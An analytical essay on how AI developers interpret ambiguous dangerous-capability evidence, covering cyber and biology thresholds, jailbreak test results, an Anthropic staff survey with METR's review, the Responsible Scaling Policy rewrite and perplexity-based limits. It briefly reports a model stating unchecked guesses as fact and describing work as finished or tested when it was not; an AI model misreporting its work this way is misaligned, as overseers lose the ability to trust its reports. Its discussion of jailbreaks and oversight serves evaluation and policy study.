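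However, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced truly new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. It sometimes carried out plans after noticing they were flawed. Anthropic also argued that AI models usually do worse in real use than in tests, so it gave less weight to impressive test results. The rule is sensible in general, but a developer could use it to discount almost any alarming score.

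The wording of the threshold also mattered. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It could still place the model below the threshold because the threshold requires a model to replace scarce experts, not just help them. Anthropic introduced this wording when it revised its own policy in 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worries that the wording leaves out other ways a model could help produce such weapons.

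### Proving an ability and ruling one out

The two companies also reached opposite kinds of conclusion. A single working attack can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failed attempts, however many, cannot show that it lacks one, because the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI itself describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

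If Astra had failed to break into the browser, OpenAI's judgment would therefore have been much more ambiguous, even though the subject would still have been cybersecurity. Developers usually have a financial interest in concluding that a model is below a threshold, since crossing it can require stronger safeguards or a delay. When a model fails at such a task, that conclusion is also the harder one to disprove. The website gentic.news similarly argues that, for biological risk, gaps in measurement push decisions towards "not crossed". It suggests adding intermediate warning levels so that uncertain evidence would lead to more caution.

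The effect of uncertainty depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Under a rule that treats the threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule it out, the developer needs stronger safeguards. Under a rule that goes by what is most likely, it doesn't. OpenAI applied something like the first rule to Astra's cyber abilities in August. Anthropic did the same for known weapons, but its conclusion about Mythos 5 and novel weapons followed something closer to the second. The choice between these rules is discretionary and can matter more than any of the tests.

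### Discretion in the cyber case

Some of OpenAI's judgments about Astra were ambiguous too. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" systems and "hardened" targets. Irregular saw no successful attacks on targets it considered fully hardened, and Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. A developer who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited these results, but OpenAI gave more weight to its own successful attacks.

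The larger question was whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI decided that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model was Critical. The evidence included tests by four outside organisations for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do things its developer has tried to prevent. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them.

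Deciding whether this was sufficient required judgment as well as test results. On one set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on its predecessor's 59%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk could be much lower, because OpenAI also monitors conversations, blocks harmful responses and bans users. It could also be higher if attackers learn from their failures or share a method that works. OpenAI's leaders had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and they published only a summary of the internal report they used.

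Developers can also change safeguards after a release. Anthropic wrote that it had made Fable 5's safeguards broad so that it could launch the model sooner, and that it would make them more precise later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests the safeguards blocked by about 85%. It wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and work in areas such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

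This change could have made the model more useful without making it more dangerous. If the safeguards had blocked 1,000 requests a day and only 50 were harmful, Anthropic could have stopped blocking 850 harmless ones and still caught all 50. But the same 85% cut could also have let some of the 50 through. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know which requests Anthropic had stopped blocking and agree with its view of which were harmful.

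### Why the contrast does not show bias

OpenAI announced bad news where the evidence could be checked, and Anthropic judged in its own favor where the evidence was ambiguous. We would expect this if ambiguity let financial interest bias their judgment, but there are other good explanations.

The simplest explanation is that both companies were right. Astra may have had Critical cyber abilities, and Mythos 5 may have been unable to replace a world-leading weapons specialist. Comparing judgments within one company avoids some of the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same system card, OpenAI placed Astra at the highest level for cyber ability, where OpenAI had working attacks as evidence, but below the highest level for biology, where OpenAI had trouble setting cut-offs. This also fits the claim about ambiguity. But a model can easily be better at hacking than at biology, and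 Astra's scores on the biology tests were mostly well below the cut-offs.

It is also unclear which conclusion was more profitable for OpenAI. A dangerous model can be good publicity, because customers often want the skills that make it dangerous. OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach the Critical level. A security company that reads this may be more inclined to buy access. If the label attracted enough customers to make up for the delay, OpenAI's financial interest may have favoured the Critical conclusion, even though it looked likely to cost the company money.

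Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be below the threshold but still added new safeguards that restricted advanced biology, so it gained less from the judgment than it might seem. Suspecting that money influenced the judgment would be easier if Anthropic had used it to justify releasing the model without extra protection.

Anthropic has also decided this kind of uncertain case against its short-term interest. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, although it was uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. These protections are meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to misuse for chemical or biological weapons. They cost money and can block legitimate work, and Anthropic could easily have used the uncertainty as an excuse to leave them out.

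Anthropic's 2025 decision to add protections is evidence that developers don't always use ambiguity to choose the cheaper answer. There may still be a smaller bias, because a company can be cautious in one case and lenient in another. Anthropic also had a longer-term financial reason to be careful, since some of the organisations that buy its models need to trust them. And adding protections cost much less than holding Opus 4 back would have, because Anthropic could still release the model.

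## A staff survey on automated research and its outside review

AI developers also watch for models that could automate AI research, because such a model might speed up progress so much that safety checks could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later reviewed Anthropic's reasoning, so outsiders can follow this judgment in more detail than most.

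### Why the answer depended on a survey

At the time, a model would cross Anthropic's threshold if it could do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at the company. Anthropic had tests for ruling this out. Because they were easier than the job, a model that failed them could not do the job, but one that passed might still be unable to do it.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster with the help of experimental software. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. On a set of small research tasks, it scored 0.612, when a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule out the ability. It failed a few tests, but Anthropic decided that the tests were no longer useful for ruling out the ability.

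Anthropic then asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, with better tools and supporting software, Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five to clarify their views. It reported that each of them had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

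In its February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

### METR's verdict

In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review. METR recommends the original, which covers the Risk Report as METR received it. The updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

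METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. METR based its agreement on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research during months of public use.

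The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), rates most of the problems in the table. METR did not classify them by source of ambiguity, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Problem | METR's rating | Main source of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered any chance below 50% | Significant | Discretion over method |
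| Staff may misjudge how much AI affects their work | Significant | Uncertain evidence |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Vague standard |
| Other fields might become automated before AI research | Significant | Uncertain evidence |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original review only) | Discretion over method |
| The survey's title and wording pointed towards ruling the ability out | Minor | Discretion over method |
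| Anthropic followed up only answers that implied more risk | Minor | Discretion over method |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Uncertain evidence |

METR called a problem "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty but did not change the overall conclusion. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some problems "critical". The ratings therefore understate how much these problems mattered in February, when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

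Slow feedback also played a part, although METR did not list it. The employees were predicting what the model could do with tools that did not exist yet, so no one could check their predictions unless someone built the tools.

Anthropic could veto the review, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. Anthropic also checked the text for sensitive information but removed nothing. A company with a veto could let the public see only the reviews it is willing to tolerate. Anthropic did allow this critical review to appear, and METR had been free to say publicly that it was working on a review, so people might have noticed if it had never come out. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not block publication.

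### What "unlikely" could mean

An employee who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to give the same answer as one who thought the chance was 45%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. But a 30% chance would be hard to describe as very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

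Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that asking about a 50% chance was the wrong question, because Anthropic was supposed to rule the ability out, not just find it unlikely. On this view, even a 10% chance should have counted as crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic was right to release the model.

It was also unclear how many employees would have had to say "yes" to change the conclusion. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had set a cut-off in advance. It would consider the model below the threshold if most surveyed employees thought the model could not replace a junior researcher, and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this was too lenient. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of employees thought the model could do the job, that would be considerable evidence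 that it could. Greenblatt still thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold.

Anthropic set no cut-off for Opus 4.6, saying only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" for a model that had crossed the threshold. Before the follow-up, five of 16 employees (31%) had given answers other than "unlikely". That is more than the 25% that would have worried Greenblatt, so the follow-up made a big difference to what the survey seemed to show.

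### Following up only some of the answers

Following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a company surveys 100 employees, and 50 of them think a model can do a job. One in ten people misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Five of the people who think the model can do it say "no", and five of the others say "yes", so the mistakes cancel out and the survey correctly counts 50. If the company then checks only the "yes" answers, it corrects five mistakes but misses the other five, and the count falls to 45.

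However, checking only one side can make a survey more accurate. If 10 of the 100 employees think the model can do the job, nine of them will say "yes", and so will nine people who misread the question. The first count is 18. Checking the "yes" answers reduces it to nine, much closer to the true figure of 10. So one-sided follow-up works well if the ability really is rare or absent, but the survey was supposed to find out whether it is.

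Second thoughts cause a similar problem. Suppose a conversation leads one in three people to change their answer, whichever answer they gave first. If Anthropic had talked only to the five people who didn't say "unlikely", it would have expected the number not saying "unlikely" to fall to about three. If it had talked to all 16, about four of the other 11 would also have switched, and the number would have risen to about seven.

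These numbers are invented, but Anthropic reported misunderstandings and second thoughts among the five. If so many of them had misunderstood the threshold, some of the other 11 probably had too. For example, someone might have answered "unlikely" while imagining a more senior researcher. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by clarifying the question and asking all 16 people again.

METR raised a different concern, that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

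One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the answer as a "no". METR thought it would be more accurate to say that 15 people had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered. The difference is small, but that person's first answer had been more worrying, so "none of the participants" sounded more certain than the evidence justified.

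The Risk Report also dropped the word "modest" from the survey's question about "modest" improvements to the model's supporting software. METR considered this a minor issue that slightly overstated the result. But the word mattered to some employees, who thought the model could already do the job with powerful enough supporting software.

### Innocent explanations

Most of these choices have reasonable explanations. Several of the five had given answers that seemed to contradict each other, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but could not handle week-long tasks even with human help, so it made sense to ask them what they meant. Anthropic could also have checked the other 11 for contradictions, such as saying that the model made them far more productive but was unlikely to replace anyone.

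The survey included a statement to employees that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" the need for stronger safeguards. That wording mentions both possibilities, and METR did not think explaining the purpose was inappropriate. The heading above the key question was less neutral, because it referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

Anthropic was also fairly open about the weaknesses of its case. Its system card gave the employees' first answers and described the follow-up, which made much of the criticism possible. In the card, Anthropic also called the case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model".

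METR's objections mostly concern choices that made the model look less capable or the conclusion more certain. Systematic bias could produce this pattern, but so could the review process, since a reviewer looks for reasons to doubt a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic also made some cautious choices. For example, it tested several versions of the model from different stages of training and considered all their scores, not just those of the released version.

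Nothing in these documents shows that money caused any of the choices. Anthropic also had less to gain from a "no" than it might seem, because crossing the threshold would have required security measures that were already in place and a written assessment of the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals. Anthropic decided to publish such an assessment anyway because it was unsure about the threshold. A "yes" could still have brought pressure to slow down, although it might also have been good publicity, as with Astra.

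### From a survey to one person's judgment

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought that three months of work on its supporting software would give it a 50% chance of being able to. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the employees, as the numbers had in February, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

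Publishing the answers unchanged was an improvement. But Anthropic still used the February follow-up as a reason to discount them, and that follow-up could only have lowered the numbers. The share of employees who gave worrying answers was about the same as before, 28% versus 31%, even though the model was much stronger. With so few people, this could be chance, but it suggests that the survey was not a very sensitive measure.

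Anthropic concluded that the survey results were consistent with the model being unable to replace a researcher. Mowshowitz thought it should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being able to replace one. He thought they didn't, and if so, they can't settle the question.

However, Anthropic no longer relied mainly on the survey. It had redefined the threshold as replacing its research staff as a whole or dramatically speeding up AI progress, and it based its conclusion mainly on the view of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. Anthropic considered this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to explain. One well-informed person may judge better than 18 people answering a quick survey, but outsiders can't check that person's judgment by counting answers or examining how questions were worded.

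Anthropic also investigated employees' claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims could have biased this result. This method would have missed any contributions that employees had overlooked or underestimated.

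### How much faster research was going

Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average. Anthropic was concerned about a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It calculated that the estimated gain would not be enough to cause this, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this calculation. The post assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from using more computing power to train models. If the computing power for experiments stays the same and employees work *L* times as fast, the overall pace of progress becomes

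(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

times what it was. The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. When L = 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an L of only about 5.3, not the 40 or so that Anthropic's estimate implies.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent. According to the post, values of 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible. With L = 4, these would make progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, so the same survey result could be well below the level that concerned Anthropic or slightly above it.

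The post expresses doubt that employees were working the equivalent of four times as fast, and its guess at the true figure is about 1.55. It doesn't conclude that Mythos Preview had nearly doubled the pace of progress. Its main criticism is that Anthropic did not explain what it meant by productivity or how it ran the survey. For instance, someone who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time is not four times as productive if they spend most of the day in meetings. The post recommends that an outside organisation run such surveys, which would also give the company less discretion over the questions and the follow-up.

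### Mythos 5 and METR's own tests

Anthropic did not need a new survey for Claude Opus 4.8 in May because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. This shortcut is sensible, but if the judgment about Mythos Preview was wrong, the one about Opus 4.8 could be wrong for the same reason.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was more capable, so Anthropic assessed it directly. This time Anthropic relied mainly on its experience using the model and on measures of how fast its AI research was progressing. To support its view that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, Anthropic searched 886 work sessions for mistakes. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or tested when it was not. In one case, the model told an engineer that a software update was running without problems after checking for only one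 type of error.

These sessions are better evidence than a general impression because they show what the model did in real work. But Anthropic did not report how often its human researchers make similar mistakes, and anyone who looks for failures will find some in almost any employee's work. Anthropic also published four examples of more typical sessions, most of which were largely successful. An outsider would need to know how the model compares with people across a fair sample of tasks, including tasks that take weeks.

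METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it made poor choices about what to focus on in a more open-ended research task. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because too few of its tasks were hard enough.

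METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for advanced projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic. Anthropic correctly described METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion, but worded that conclusion more strongly, saying the model was "well below" the level of its human engineers. METR's view was also not entirely independent, because it relied partly on information from Anthropic.

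According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company will use only internally. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used the model for months. Outsiders can't get this kind of evidence about an internal model, so they have to depend more on what Anthropic tells them and on any tests it allows.

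## Fixed thresholds or flexible judgment in AI safety policies

Firmer rules, which state in advance what counts as dangerous and what the developer must then do, might leave developers less room to interpret their own evidence. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began as an attempt to set such rules, but in February 2026 the company rewrote it and dropped some of its firmest commitments. Defenders and critics of the rewrite both worried about biased judgment but disagreed about which kind of policy makes it worse.

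### If-then commitments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, paired capability thresholds with specific safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready when a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

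The rules were never that firm. Anthropic left the safeguards for the higher levels largely undefined, and the rules allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic could also amend the policy. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that such theft added little to the risks the safeguards were meant to address, which may be right. But a fixed rule gives limited protection against bias if the company can change it just before it applies.

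### The zone of ambiguity

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

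Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It said it had added the relevant safeguards anyway in such cases, but that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. As with the tax practitioners' numerical standard, the threshold left open how to interpret the evidence.

Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because governments had done little about AI safety and because one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. It cited a report from the research institute RAND, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

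| Subject | Before February 2026 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Implied promise to pause | Promise to delay only in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Theft by state-backed hackers | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels, subject to the escape clause | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being the ability to replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
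| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also Risk Reports every three to six months and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals |

The new research threshold looks the most convenient of these changes for Anthropic. On 10 February, after the staff survey about Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it removed the lower threshold. Removing it did not save Anthropic much work, because the company had already chosen to publish the kind of risk assessment that crossing the threshold would have required.

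Anthropic has also struggled to define the replacement threshold. In February, it was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that "progress" meant gains in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

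In July, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but something else slowed progress by the same amount. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision has a reasonable explanation, but a company that keeps revising a threshold can also, intentionally or not, change it so that its latest model does not cross it.

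### The case for firm rules

No law forced Anthropic to keep its promises, so the main penalty for breaking them was public anger. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy worked this way, and that goals the company openly calls nonbinding will not have the same force. He also quotes the critic Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees insisted more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, accepts that staff made the old commitments sound more binding than they were.

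In a second post with the same title, Mowshowitz objects to the new policy's reliance on "strong arguments" that a model is safe. Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough, and Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if enough depends on the answer. This is motivated reasoning as Kunda described it, except that the company is both the reasoner and the dispassionate observer it has to persuade. Even readers who trust Anthropic may not want OpenAI, Google or Meta to judge themselves this way.

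A flexible policy can also let risk grow without anyone noticing. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. For example, a company might accept a 1% risk with one model, 1.5% with the next and 2% with the one after that, although it would have rejected 2% at the start.

Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have kept every promise regardless of the consequences, and gives it credit for announcing the change before it had to break one. Mowshowitz also thinks that by the time the company released Opus 4.6, it was mostly relying on its own sense of what was reasonable. If so, the old thresholds were not preventing the kind of judgment that critics fear the new policy will allow.

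### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he argues that rigid policies also do harm, because AI changes quickly and nobody can reliably predict which safeguards will matter most.

A company that makes the wrong safety commitment may misdirect its effort. To make its models harder to steal, Anthropic worked on limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention from many small, unglamorous security improvements. People who find a requirement unreasonable may also follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, and the burden can turn others against safety measures in general.

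Karnofsky thinks firm targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy committed Anthropic to making its models hard to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons. Many busy teams had to cooperate to do this, and Karnofsky doubts they would have managed it without a public goal. The targets for more dangerous models didn't have this effect. They were so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

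The out-of-reach targets also put what Karnofsky calls "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the matching requirements in that time without slowing down drastically, perhaps by pausing for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good. This created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track.

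Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he expects Risk Reports to be more honest now that a worrying conclusion does not trigger such a heavy penalty.

Karnofsky objects that competitors would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity, in reply to the argument that a company should accept the penalty if its models are dangerous. There may also be a long period in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet persuade others that it is high, and a pause then might look like a false alarm. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

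Karnofsky's account is valuable evidence because he worked on the policy and felt the pressure directly. But it is one person's impression, offered in defence of looser rules, and it does not show that the pressure changed any verdict. The pressure was also not purely financial, since he thought a pause would be bad for the world. An employee who believes that Anthropic's success makes AI safer has both a moral and a financial reason to reach the same conclusion, and may find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

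Karnofsky's view of competitors may also be less well supported than it was in February. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that in September the four biggest AI developers all endorsed slower development, though it is much easier to agree that everyone should slow down than to do it.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had left its promise to pause in place and then used the escape clause, it would instead have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk competitors were already creating. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it will not follow.

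Their main remaining objection is that the new system still relies on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. The policy requires outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's leaders or trustees decide whether both conditions are met.

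Anthropic has since strengthened outside review a little. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky points out that the company's employees could be a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofits that might do this work. A nonprofit could therefore meet this requirement and still have a reason to avoid offending Anthropic's staff.

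### Why a heavy penalty can backfire

In the simple model of a leaning valuer, the lean is *b* × *w*, where *b* is the reward for leaning and *w* is the width of the defensible range. Mowshowitz worries about policies that widen the range, and Karnofsky worries about penalties that increase the reward for leaning. The numbers here are invented.

| Policy and evidence | Reward for leaning (*b*) | Defensible range (*w*) | Lean |
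|---|---|---|---|
| Loose policy, mild consequences | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Firm threshold, mild penalty, ambiguous evidence | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Firm threshold, heavy penalty, ambiguous evidence | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Firm threshold, heavy penalty, clear evidence | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A firm threshold with a heavy penalty biases judgment least when the evidence is clear and most when it is ambiguous. It might therefore work well for a cyber threshold that a model can cross only by carrying out a successful attack, but badly for novel biological weapons or automated research. Anthropic's early experience partly fits this. It activated ASL-3 safeguards despite its uncertainty when they were affordable, and Karnofsky felt the pressure mainly over the much more expensive requirements that came next.

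Loose policies have another weakness, which the table leaves out. After assessing the risk, the company still has to decide whether to release the model, and it earns money if it does. Under the new policy, Anthropic could report frankly that a model is dangerous and then conclude that the benefits justify the danger. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that decision. Removing the penalty might make the risk assessment more honest but leave the same financial interest to bias the release decision.

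The penalty also distorts judgment more if it applies all at once. Suppose a developer must pause, at a cost of $1 billion, if the chance that its model has crossed a threshold is above 50%. An assessor who lowers the estimate from 51% to 49% saves the developer $1 billion. If each percentage point instead required $10 million of extra safeguards, the same change would save only $20 million. Anthropic's current policy says that earlier thresholds with less demanding consequences may be sensible, but it does not include any for automated research.

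Events in November 2026 offer a rough test of Karnofsky's argument. If the threat of a pause had discouraged Anthropic from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, it should find that easier now. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company declared in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before, the company had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

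This fits Karnofsky's argument, but Anthropic's models had also become much more capable since February. The filing was part of a prospectus for investors, some of whom might see rapid, AI-driven research as a reason to buy shares. Anthropic may therefore have had a financial reason to make the admission.

The admission may also have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic did not recognise this promptly even though it had ended its promise to pause. Any delay could reflect bias or just the difficulty of measuring progress as it happens.

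### Limits based on perplexity

A threshold would leave less room for argument if it used a number a computer can calculate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

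OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. If it always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

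The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open math problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

A limit on perplexity is easier to check than a promise to make a strong argument. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a similar point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but they think developers could still game the limit. They note that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is.

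Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so the measurement doesn't reflect any abilities gained in that stage. Developers can also change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

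The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how far a model's loss can diverge from its ability. Lower loss means better prediction, and a higher score on Anthropic's index means a more capable model.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

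A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have been easy to check, but it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

A limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that when perplexity stays the same, models that anyone can download improve about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same applies to the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if the limit leads companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

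The proposal leaves room for judgment in two other places. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels, and they cannot repeat the test. Pachocki would also let companies pass a limit once they have reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. If a company decides for itself whether it has reached the milestone, the most profitable judgment will again be hard for outsiders to check.

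Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would make it harder to game any one of them. But a company that chooses how much weight each measure gets can emphasise the most reassuring one. A rule that requires action when any measure passes its limit would avoid this. Outsiders would still need access to check the numbers. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

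### What the law leaves to developers

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both expect major developers to have a safety framework, but neither sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer decides which capability thresholds would signal such a risk, how to test for them, and which safeguards to apply.

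The EU Code, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, similarly lets them define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. They must justify these choices and make the levels measurable, but they choose the measure.

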